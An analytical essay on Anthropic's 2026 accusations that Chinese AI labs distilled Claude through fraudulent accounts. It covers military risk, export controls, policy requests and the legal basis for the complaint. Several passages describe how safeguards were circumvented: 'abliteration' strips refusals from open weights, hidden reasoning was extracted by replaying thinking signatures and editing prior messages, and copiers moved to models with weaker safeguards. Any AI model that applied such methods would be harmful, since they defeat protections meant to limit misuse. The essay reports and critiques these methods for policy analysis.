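Anthropic told Fox News that it had no evidence the Chinese government had directly coordinated the campaigns. The admission matters because readers could easily take a warning about military use to mean the military had ordered the copying. The US agencies went a little further in September, judging that the government was likely aware of the copying.

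The military argument doesn't depend on coordination, though. A lab might copy Claude purely to sell a better product, and the army could adopt it later. China's National Intelligence Law also requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a lab would find it hard to refuse. If the model is open-weight, the army can use it without the lab's cooperation.

Safeguards matter less here than Anthropic implied when it wrote about "unprotected capabilities". An army that has a model's weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, so a copy with excellent safeguards would be nearly as useful to the army as one with none. The army would gain from the model's ability but would still need chips to run it on a large scale, as the previous section showed.

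Copying does give a military one advantage over using Claude through a proxy service. Anthropic can detect suspicious requests to Claude and close the accounts that send them, as it did with the labs. But it can't see what anyone does with a copied model on their own computers or switch the model off.

Anthropic objects to military use by authoritarian governments, not to military use in general. Fox News mentioned in the same article that the American military had reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

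### Open-weight release

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can add filters, watch for misuse and close accounts. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights. Users who run the model themselves can leave out the filters and remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. One method, which CAISI calls "abliteration", finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. The House committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model at a few thousand dollars in computing power. The weights are also hard to trace, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere have already used Chinese open-weight models for jobs such as customer assistance and coding.

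The committees' main example was GLM-5.3. They wrote that it could build complete cyber exploits on its own at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They attributed this claim to "an American frontier AI developer", evidently Anthropic. They concluded that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

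Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable, but they don't agree that it has caught up with the leading models. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. In July, before GLM-5.3 came out, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. A lead of four or five months would fit both the committees' example and UK AISI's estimate.

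The committees also described a real attack in late September and early October, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports the committees cited, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The tool was meant for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. The committees did not connect the model's abilities to Claude.

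Open weights would be just as dangerous if a lab had trained its model entirely on its own work. People can also strip the refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss, and nobody accuses OpenAI of copying Claude to make it. Zhipu says it improved GLM-5.3 through its own efforts. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu used the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. Axios reported that Zhipu had specifically trained GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity.

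Claude could still have helped, because the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Zhipu came shortly before the announcement and could have supplied some of the training tasks. Even if they did, stopping distillation would at most have delayed GLM-5.3, unless Zhipu could not have found or paid for another source of tasks.

A delay could still be valuable. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each extra month before attackers have a similar model gives defenders time to find and fix more flaws, and even a month or two would matter to a bank that hasn't installed its updates. If distillation has cut the American lead by as much as Chhabra thinks, defenders have lost about half of the time they would have had.

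Zhipu argues that restricting these models also has drawbacks. It says advanced cyber defence tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not only to those a few American companies select. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program might never get access to Mythos Preview, but can download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for flaws. An attacker can do the same, and needs to find only one flaw that the volunteer has not yet fixed.

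## What did Anthropic ask the government to do?

In February, Anthropic asked the US government to do little beyond keeping its chip export controls. It called for fast, coordinated action against distillation, but proposed no law and no punishment for the companies it accused. It was much more specific in June, when it wrote to two senators about Alibaba. It backed closer intelligence sharing between the government and AI companies, and asked for clearer antitrust rules, tighter limits on China's access to computing power and penalties for firms that copy American models. The antitrust and penalty requests deal with copying directly. Anthropic had already asked Congress for tighter chip controls in 2025, without mentioning distillation.

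### The February post

Anthropic addressed its February appeal to AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers. It needed the cloud providers' help because the resellers' accounts also accessed Claude through outside cloud platforms, where Anthropic presumably knows less about who the customers are.

The post gave policymakers much less to do. Anthropic wrote that distillation attacks "reinforce the rationale for export controls", which supported existing policy and implied that policymakers should oppose loosening it, but the post offered them little else to act on. It did not mention the H200, smuggling or the renting of chips abroad, although Washington was arguing about H200 sales and smuggling that week.

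Anthropic also listed what it was doing itself:

- running programs that look for distillation in its traffic, including prompts that try to make Claude write out its reasoning and groups of accounts that act together
- sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities"
- checking applicants more carefully for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up accounts, the routes that people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited most
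- developing changes to Claude and its interface that would make the answers less useful for training another model, without making them worse for customers

Making the answers less useful for training is the hardest, because an answer that helps a programmer fix a bug can also train a model to fix it. Anthropic has mostly tried to protect Claude's reasoning instead. By September it was giving users only a summary of the reasoning and a "thinking signature", which Anthropic's system uses to look up the full text when the conversation continues. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the signatures, opening new sessions and having Claude turn them back into the full text. One lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

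Anthropic added its next defence with its Fable 5.1 model. Users with new accounts can no longer change the instructions or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. Changing them was a common way to get Claude to reveal that reasoning. Some honest developers probably had reasons to edit those messages too, so the restriction is a small inconvenience for them.

In February Anthropic wrote that "no company can solve this alone". That is fair for the fraudulent accounts, since their operators use several companies' services and replace each account that Anthropic closes. But legislation would not have fixed the thinking signatures, and only Anthropic could decide how strictly to check its own customers.

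### The accusation against Alibaba

Anthropic sent its letter of 10 June to White House officials and to Senators Scott and Warren, whose committee handles export control legislation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, which drew on a copy Bloomberg had seen. The press reported the letter on 24 June.

Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of making more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. It called this "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The total was about 74% higher than for the three February campaigns combined. This time Anthropic also gave dates, 22 April to 5 June. Over those 45 days, the accounts averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in total, and roughly 1,150 each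 for the whole period. The prompts were mainly aimed at software engineering and agentic reasoning.

Anthropic described the method three months later. Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before its final answer. Alibaba saved the reasoning and turned it into examples for its Qwen models to imitate. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections, throwaway email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide who ran it. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

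By then Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two totals can't be added. But even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell in May and early June, more than 122 million remain for the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its rate after the period in the letter, or Anthropic later found traffic from that period that it had missed. In the second case, the senators would have received a considerable undercount.

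The letter also warned that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking skills. Alibaba's campaign targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rather than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos. The warning therefore assumes that copying a good model helps a lab build a better one. It probably does, but the letter's figures can't show how much.

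Alibaba did not answer the accusation. Reuters got no immediate response, according to the story that Euronext carried, and The Next Web reported that Alibaba had no comment. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, was still waiting for a reply on 25 June. For Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, the defence came from Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Like the Chinese Commerce Ministry's later statements, this did not address the fraudulent accounts. (Anthropic accused SenseTime too, in September, of training on transcripts of Claude's answers.)

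Alibaba was more combative toward the Pentagon, which had put it on a list of Chinese military companies on 8 June. Alibaba sued to get off the list, saying it had no military affiliation. Anthropic cited the listing in its letter.

Two days after the date on the letter, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could access them. The Next Web interpreted the letter as an attempt to keep the dispute over these restrictions separate from the one over distillation. The dates make this unlikely, unless Anthropic knew the order was coming.

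### Sharing information about the copiers

Anthropic's letter was closer to an endorsement of intelligence sharing than a request for it. Anthropic supported the government's efforts to work with AI companies, including by exchanging intelligence about threats. In Michael Kratsios's April memo, the White House had already promised to tell American labs what it knew about foreign distillation campaigns. Anthropic pointed out that Alibaba had continued its campaign after that memo.

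The government and the labs have different information. Anthropic has the prompts, payment details and network addresses, but it may not know who owns the company behind an account. MiniMax, for example, used a shell company with no obvious links to it. Anthropic found that connection, but an intelligence agency may be able to find others that no lab could trace from its own logs. It can also warn several labs at once.

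The agencies could gain as much from the arrangement as the labs. When Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic received material that intelligence services would want to see. One user, whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, had loaded surveillance data about a single person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another request exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

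Sharing prompts from resellers' accounts would harm ordinary customers, whose prompts pass through the same accounts. The user conversations that Xiaomi sent to Claude included the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people. Investigators can usually trace a reseller from network addresses and payment patterns without reading anyone's prompts, so sharing only those records would avoid most of the harm.

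Anthropic also asked the administration to clarify its antitrust guidelines so that American labs could share more information about distillation. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers. If they shared lists of suspicious accounts and all refused to serve them, an account holder could call it a boycott. Sharing details about what large customers buy could also help the companies keep prices up.

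It isn't clear how much antitrust law was keeping the labs from sharing information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that companies are unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats, and Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with other labs in February. But a distiller who buys access through a reseller hasn't broken into anything, so a cautious lawyer might doubt that the 2014 statement applies. New guidance could easily settle the question.

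Zhipu's campaign before the release of GLM-5.3 shows why the labs want to share information. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable, but gave up when Fable's safeguards interfered. It then gave its hacking challenges to another American lab's top model and had the older Claude Opus 4.6 grade the answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff switched because they thought these models had weaker safeguards. A lab with strong defences may therefore divert the copying to a competitor. Each company could see only part of the campaign in its own records.

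Today, a customer whom Anthropic wrongly suspects can go to OpenAI or Google. If all three worked from the same list, that customer could lose access to all the best American models at the same time, possibly without learning why. Small American developers are at greater risk than most because some of them also train on the large labs' outputs, and loosely written guidance could let the large labs act against them together. The government could reduce both dangers by limiting what the labs share to technical evidence of fraud and requiring a way to appeal.

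OpenAI had wanted something similar. According to the Taipei Times, it began privately raising concerns about distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1. A year later, its memo asked the government to work out defensive norms with industry. The labs would do most of that work and pay for it, while Anthropic's other requests would put most of the cost on others.

### Chips and rented computers

Anthropic repeated its support for chip controls in the letter. RANE (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic wanted Congress to use these controls to limit China's access to advanced American computing power. Access includes renting chips as well as buying them, and in June the rules still let Chinese companies rent the chips abroad.

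Anthropic had set out its reasons at greater length on 14 May in *2028* (2026), a policy paper that imagines two versions of the year 2028. In one, the United States has a commanding lead in AI, and in the other, China has nearly caught up or moved ahead. The paper blamed the narrow gap between the two countries on distillation and on "loopholes" in the export controls, and argued that ending both could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that the timing was no coincidence, as President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chips and cloud access.

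The paper had a good answer to the worry that Chinese chipmakers will fill the gap. It cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is roughly right, Chinese labs can't replace American chips for years, whatever Huawei gains from having less competition at home.

Nvidia would bear the largest direct cost. Jack Clark told the House Select Committee in September 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of its H20 chips in the first quarter of that year. Nvidia has since stopped selling the more powerful H200 to China, so a ban would cost it less now, but it would also prevent Nvidia from resuming sales. Anthropic would lose almost nothing, since it doesn't sell Claude in China, and it might find chips easier to get if Nvidia had fewer customers.

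Limits on renting would hurt different companies, above all data-centre operators in Southeast Asia and the cloud companies that serve Chinese customers from there. Cloud companies would also have to identify their actual customers, including those who use intermediaries. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, run large cloud businesses and would have to make these checks. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) discussed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, as one way to block this kind of access.

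Neither measure would do much against the copying itself, which takes few chips.

*2028* also made a safety argument for a longer lead. When Chinese labs are close behind, Anthropic wrote, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models faster and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate. A longer American lead would give everyone more time. This is the best reason for people who don't care which country wins to support the controls, but it is seriously incomplete, because Anthropic also races against OpenAI and Google, and export controls don't slow them down. A lead over China would make AI safer only if the American labs, or their government, used some of the extra time to be more careful.

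### Penalties

Anthropic's newest request, made in June, was for penalties against firms that use the technique. In February it had named three companies without saying what should happen to them.

A ban from Claude does a Chinese lab very little harm. None of these labs had permission to use Claude, and Alibaba had another pool of accounts ready when it lost one. A penalty would have to hurt the lab in some other way, for instance by cutting it off from American chips, software, banks or investors. Osmonbekov pointed out that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim were already planning an amendment to the defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese firms that improperly access the output of American models.

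How much this would deter a lab depends on what it has to lose. Alibaba is listed in New York and does business around the world, and its American shares fell more than 3% on news of the letter. A smaller lab that sells mostly in China, and already gets its chips through middlemen, has less reason to worry. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) doubts that the United States can win this fight. Penalties on AI labs also leave the resellers in business.

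American labs would gain the most if penalties worked. Anthropic had a particular interest that month because it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, when investors valued it at $965 billion, and cheaper models trained on Claude's answers could take away customers. The harm would extend well beyond the Chinese labs. Companies such as Airbnb and Anysphere have built services on Chinese open-weight models, and broad sanctions could make those models legally risky to use. China could also retaliate against American firms outside the dispute. According to the Reuters story, the Commerce Department had already held off blacklisting DeepSeek for fear of provoking Beijing, although an interagency committee had judged the company a national security risk.

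The government would also need evidence it could defend in court, as Alibaba's suit over the Pentagon list shows. Anthropic could show officials its unpublished logs in confidence, but a company facing sanctions would want to challenge the logs.

The law would also need to define what it forbids. In September Anthropic defined illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to reproduce a model's abilities without authorisation. That definition would exclude an academic who openly collects a few thousand answers. It is less clear whether it would cover a company like SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors and may never have opened an account to collect them itself.

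### What Anthropic wanted before and after

Anthropic's requests grew over ten months, although chips appear in all of them.

| Date | Occasion | What Anthropic wanted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Written answers to the House Select Committee | No H20 sales to China, action on smuggling, money for enforcement, a permanent CAISI |
| February 2026 | Blog post | Continued export controls and "rapid, coordinated action" |
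| May 2026 | Policy paper | Tighter limits on computing power, action against distillation, faster adoption of AI in democracies |
| June 2026 | Letter to two senators | Intelligence sharing, antitrust guidance, tighter limits on computing power, penalties |
| July 2026 | Aspen Security Forum | Tighter export controls to lengthen the American lead |

In the 2025 answers, Clark was most worried about the H20 chip, which the government had recently agreed to license for China. He argued that its fast memory made it especially good at running models for users, better by some measures than the H100, which the rules banned. He also cited a $390 million scheme to smuggle servers through Singapore to DeepSeek. He praised a House proposal to give $303 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

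He also wanted Congress to make CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, permanent by law and give it more staff and secure computers. In support, he cited Anthropic's own tests, in which an updated R1 refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12 of them, so they still answered about half. Anthropic didn't repeat the CAISI request in February, though it would have suited that month's post, which warned about missing safeguards.

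Clark explained DeepSeek's progress without mentioning distillation. He told the committee that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6, and that DeepSeek had probably trained R1's base model on chips it bought before the United States banned them. He thought a chip shortage had since held the company back. Five months later, Anthropic told the public that Chinese labs' advances depended "in significant part" on copying. DeepSeek could have relied on both chips and copying, and Anthropic may have learned a lot in those months. But Anthropic clearly did not need the argument about distillation to reach its position on chips.

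By July, Anthropic was attributing most of the lost US lead to distillation. According to Seth, Chhabra told the Aspen forum that virtually all of China's leading labs were now distilling American models. He thought the lead could have been at most 18 months without copying, which is the lead Clark said the United States had before R1. If Chhabra took that figure from Clark, he was attributing all of the narrowing to distillation, including whatever DeepSeek achieved with its own engineering and the chips it bought in time.

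The May target was ambitious by Chhabra's estimates. He thought the American lead would be 12 to 18 months if nobody had ever copied an American model, which covers only the lower half of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wanted. A lead longer than 18 months would require tighter controls on computing power or faster progress in the United States. Even a perfectly effective ban on distillation would not immediately restore a 12-month lead, because Chinese labs would keep what they had already copied.

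## Was the copying illegal, and is the complaint fair?

No court has decided whether the copying was illegal. It almost certainly broke Anthropic's terms of service, and whoever ran the false accounts may have broken computer fraud law, especially if they used stolen credentials. Training a model on Claude's answers is much harder to call unlawful. Anthropic's complaint about the accounts is fair, although Anthropic itself once obtained training data unlawfully. Its complaint about the training is weaker, because Anthropic also trains on other people's work without asking.

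In February, Anthropic accused the labs of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions, which are its own rules. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described this as an allegation that they had broken "corporate law", but the sentence he quoted from Anthropic names no law. Several might apply:

| US law | The false accounts | Training on the answers |
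|---|---|---|
| Contract | Very likely a breach | Very likely a breach |
| Computer fraud | Possibly a crime, more likely with stolen credentials | Not covered |
| Trade secrets | Probably an improper way to get a secret | Unlawful only if the answers contained a secret |
| Copyright | Not relevant | Probably no claim |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Sanctions possible only if there was a trade secret | Same |
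| Export law in early 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |

### The terms of service

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's answers to build a competing model. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, Hulse, Newby and colleagues wrote that unauthorised distillation would probably breach such terms.

Breach of contract isn't a crime, though, and to win compensation Anthropic would have to prove more than the breach. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* lists what is hard to establish when traffic comes through proxies: who acted, through which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm. If a reseller opened the accounts, the reseller accepted the terms, and the lab can say it never agreed to them. Anthropic would then have to show that the reseller was acting for the lab, or that the lab knowingly got the reseller to break its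 contract. This should be easier to show for MiniMax if, as Anthropic says, its shell company ran the proxy service.

The harm is also hard to quantify. Someone paid Anthropic for many of these exchanges, so its main loss would be business that went to better Chinese models. Nobody has measured how much the copying improved those models.

### The false accounts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Prosecutors and companies that have suffered a loss can bring cases under it.

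The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The court held that he had not violated the act because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. Sokhansanj (2026) concludes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the act. A customer who signs up honestly and then trains a rival model on Claude's answers has therefore probably broken a contract but not the act.

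The false accounts make a violation more likely. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. In September Anthropic described similar conduct, writing that proxy services often use stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's paid account.

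It is less clear that using an account opened under a false name breaks the act, because Anthropic let the user in. The argument is stronger once Anthropic has told someone to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court that covers California held that a company broke the act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says the resellers replaced banned accounts within hours, so they almost certainly knew Anthropic didn't want them there. A formal letter to each lab would make it harder for the labs to claim they didn't know.

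Paying with a stolen card is fraud whatever the buyer does with the account. But a reseller that the lab knew little about may have used the card, so a prosecutor would need evidence that the lab's staff took part in the fraud or knew about it. Anthropic described stolen cards as common among proxy services and did not trace them to a particular lab. The virtual cards and throwaway email addresses behind one of Alibaba's account pools are suspicious in bulk but legal to have.

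None of this makes the training itself unlawful. SenseTime, for instance, trained on the same kind of material as the others, but the computer fraud act would probably not apply to it if it opened no false accounts to get the transcripts it bought.

### Were Claude's answers a secret?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. To win a trade secret case, Anthropic would have to show that there was a secret and that the labs acquired it by improper means. Claude's parameters and Anthropic's training methods would easily qualify as secrets, but the labs got only Claude's answers, which Anthropic sells to the public. The law also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to find out how it works.

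Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* identifies *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) as the best precedent for Anthropic. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. By the same reasoning, millions of Claude's answers might reveal a secret that a few would not.

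Sokhansanj doubts that the precedent extends that far, since *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and an allegation of copied code. Another difference also favours the labs. The insurance quotes came from an existing database, so collecting enough of them reproduced part of it, whereas Claude wrote its answers only when the labs asked. Anthropic would have to argue that the secret is Claude's ability to write those answers, which is close to saying that nobody may study how a product behaves.

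The false accounts help Anthropic show that Claude's answers were obtained by improper means, but they don't make those answers trade secrets. Federal law counts misrepresentation as an improper means, and Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that someone who accepts a provider's terms and then breaks them can't claim the protection given to honest reverse engineers. That argument may well be right.

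The trade secret claim is stronger for the campaigns that Anthropic reported later. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could get a model's full private reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained this reasoning by abusing the "thinking signatures" that are meant to keep it from customers. In the campaign described in February, DeepSeek collected reconstructed reasoning that any customer could have asked for.

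Even then, Anthropic would have to show what the lab did with the material. Beck Reed Riden expects defendants to say that they used another company's model to check their own model's answers, which also takes large numbers of structured prompts. The logs would look much the same, and the records that could settle the matter are on the lab's computers. (Anthropic's claim to have seen parts of some labs' training pipelines could help here.)

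Companies that build products on a copied model might also be at risk, because trade secret law can make someone liable if they "had reason to know" that a secret was stolen. Beck Reed Riden says it is unclear how this applies to open-weight models that anyone can download. A company that adopted one of the accused labs' models after February would find it harder to claim it didn't know, though it could reasonably reply that no court had found a theft.

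### Copyright

Copyright gives Anthropic very little protection against distillation. In the United States, it covers AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship, so Anthropic has no obvious claim to what Claude writes by itself. Anthropic's commercial terms also assign any rights it has in Claude's answers to the customer. Copyright does protect the software that runs Claude, but distillation doesn't copy that software.

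Congress could create a new right in model outputs. Sokhansanj argues against this because it would give AI companies control over how people use text the companies did not write. Such a right would also be in tension with Anthropic's defence of its own training, which relies on a broad reading of what copyright lets people do with published work.

### Sanctions without a lawsuit

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, lets the government punish foreign companies without waiting for a court case. The president must identify foreigners responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. JD Supra notes that the act then requires five sanctions from a list. The act also covers those who knowingly benefit from a theft, so a lab could not avoid sanctions by blaming its reseller.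 A sanctioned company's chief executive and directors can face sanctions personally, according to Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft*.

IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the government consider using the act against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. But the act still requires a trade secret. The government first used the act on 24 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's post, in a much simpler case. A former manager at an American defence contractor had sold hacking tools to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The contractor was supposed to sell those tools only to the US government and selected allies, whereas Anthropic sells Claude's answers to anyone it accepts as a customer.

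For this reason, Just Security recommends starting with other powers, including the Entity List. To add a company to the list, the Commerce Department needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted or may act against American national security or foreign policy interests. It doesn't have to show that the company stole anything or broke a law.

### Export law

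In February, the export rules covered advanced chips but not Claude's answers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they don't receive the software's source code or the technology behind it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). So nobody needed an export licence for the labs' exchanges with Claude, although the labs broke Anthropic's ban on access from China.

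The department took a different view in its short-lived June order on Mythos and Fable, which treated foreigners' use of the models as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export law. A San Jose software company with Canadian developers sued to overturn the order (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). The order would not have made the earlier copying illegal, because it was not retroactive and named only those two models.

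Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised a narrower possibility, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses. A single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something the export rules already cover. That could apply to an answer about how to build a restricted chipmaking machine, but it would be hard to argue the same for the bug fixes and data analysis that made up much of what the labs wanted.

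Some supporters of a tougher response agree that existing law has gaps. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) says computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably inadequate against industrial-scale copying by state-affiliated actors. It supports new legislation, with changes to protect legitimate research.

### Suing a company in China

If Anthropic had a good claim against DeepSeek, it could sue in California, but it would have to deliver the papers through the Chinese authorities, which can take many months. DeepSeek's training records would be the most useful evidence, and Chinese law forbids companies to hand data stored in China to a foreign court without official permission.

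Even if Anthropic won a lawsuit, it might struggle to collect, because the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017, but they can refuse on public-interest grounds, and a judgment against one of the country's best-known AI companies would be an obvious candidate for refusal. Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* explains that trade secret suits usually have this problem when the wrongdoer is abroad. Criminal charges would also be hard to enforce, because American prosecutors can't arrest someone who stays in China.

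Suing is more practical when the company has something to lose in the United States. Alibaba is listed in New York, so it would find an American judgment harder to ignore. MiniMax already faces a separate suit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed in Los Angeles in September 2025, alleging that its video generator copied their characters.

No American AI lab is publicly known to have sued a Chinese one over distillation. Lichtenberg noted on 24 February that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits, and none appears to have followed. The Global Times nevertheless reported in June that Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, believed Anthropic was using litigation to protect a monopoly.

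Anthropic may also have its own reasons not to sue. The defendants could demand details of how it catches distillers and how it trains Claude. A judge might rule that training on a model's answers is lawful, which would make it harder for Anthropic to tell Washington that the practice is theft.

### Anthropic's own training data

Many people responded to the February post by pointing out that Anthropic had also trained its model on work it didn't own. Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk later admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) illustrated the point about Anthropic with a cat that reports another cat for fishing from the same pier.

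Critics often cite the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic reached with authors in September 2025, which came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. That settlement was about how Anthropic obtained the books. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission, and that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. But he also ruled that it had no right to download more than seven million pirated copies and keep them in a permanent library. Anthropic settled before a jury could decide what it owed for the piracy.

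The *Bartz* ruling came from a trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts, and the settlement set no precedent. Alsup also did not decide what would happen if Claude reproduced books for its users, because the authors had not alleged that it did. Beck Reed Riden describes a later experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The researchers did not report results for Claude, but authors with similar evidence about it could bring a stronger case than the one Alsup heard. *Bartz* was also not about distillation, so it doesn't directly settle whether a lab may train on another model's answers.

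Its reasoning is still useful because Alsup judged how Anthropic got the books separately from what it did with them. If a court treated distillation the same way, the labs could be in the wrong for using false accounts even if they were free to train on what they collected. That would support the best part of Anthropic's complaint. It would also put the labs in much the same position as Anthropic, which used unlawfully obtained books in a way Alsup found lawful.

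In response to the charge of hypocrisy, Just Security argues that the Chinese labs used tens of thousands of false accounts to evade access restrictions, and that authors can sue Anthropic in American courts. The second point is a good one, because the authors got $1.5 billion from Anthropic, and Anthropic has little chance of getting anything similar from DeepSeek. Just Security adds that the government has its own reasons to keep American AI out of the Chinese military, however Anthropic trained Claude. That is true, but it defends government action rather than Anthropic.

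Anthropic's complaint about broken terms is less convincing because Reddit accuses Anthropic of the same thing. In a June 2025 suit, Reddit alleged that Anthropic broke the site's terms by taking users' posts for training, and that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputes this. DRI's *Defending the Algorithm* (2026) treats the suit as one of the first wave of cases about AI training data. If Reddit is right, the clearest remaining difference between Anthropic's conduct and the conduct it complains about would be the false identities, since Reddit does not accuse Anthropic of opening thousands of accounts in other people's names.

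Anthropic can fairly object to fraud. It has much less standing to object to others learning from its work without permission, unless it accepts that authors and websites can make the same objection.

### Anthropic's interest in the outcome

The other common objection is that Anthropic wants policies that would hold back cheaper competitors, which was the point of Tian's remark about the ladder. Sokhansanj accepts that the Chinese campaigns deserve a response, but similarly worries that new rights in model outputs would let American AI companies stop others from learning from them, even though those companies have themselves learned from published research, open-source software and their users' data.

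Anthropic has a commercial interest, but that doesn't make its evidence false. US agencies later accused the same three companies. What Anthropic left unpublished is a better reason to doubt the attribution than its motives are.

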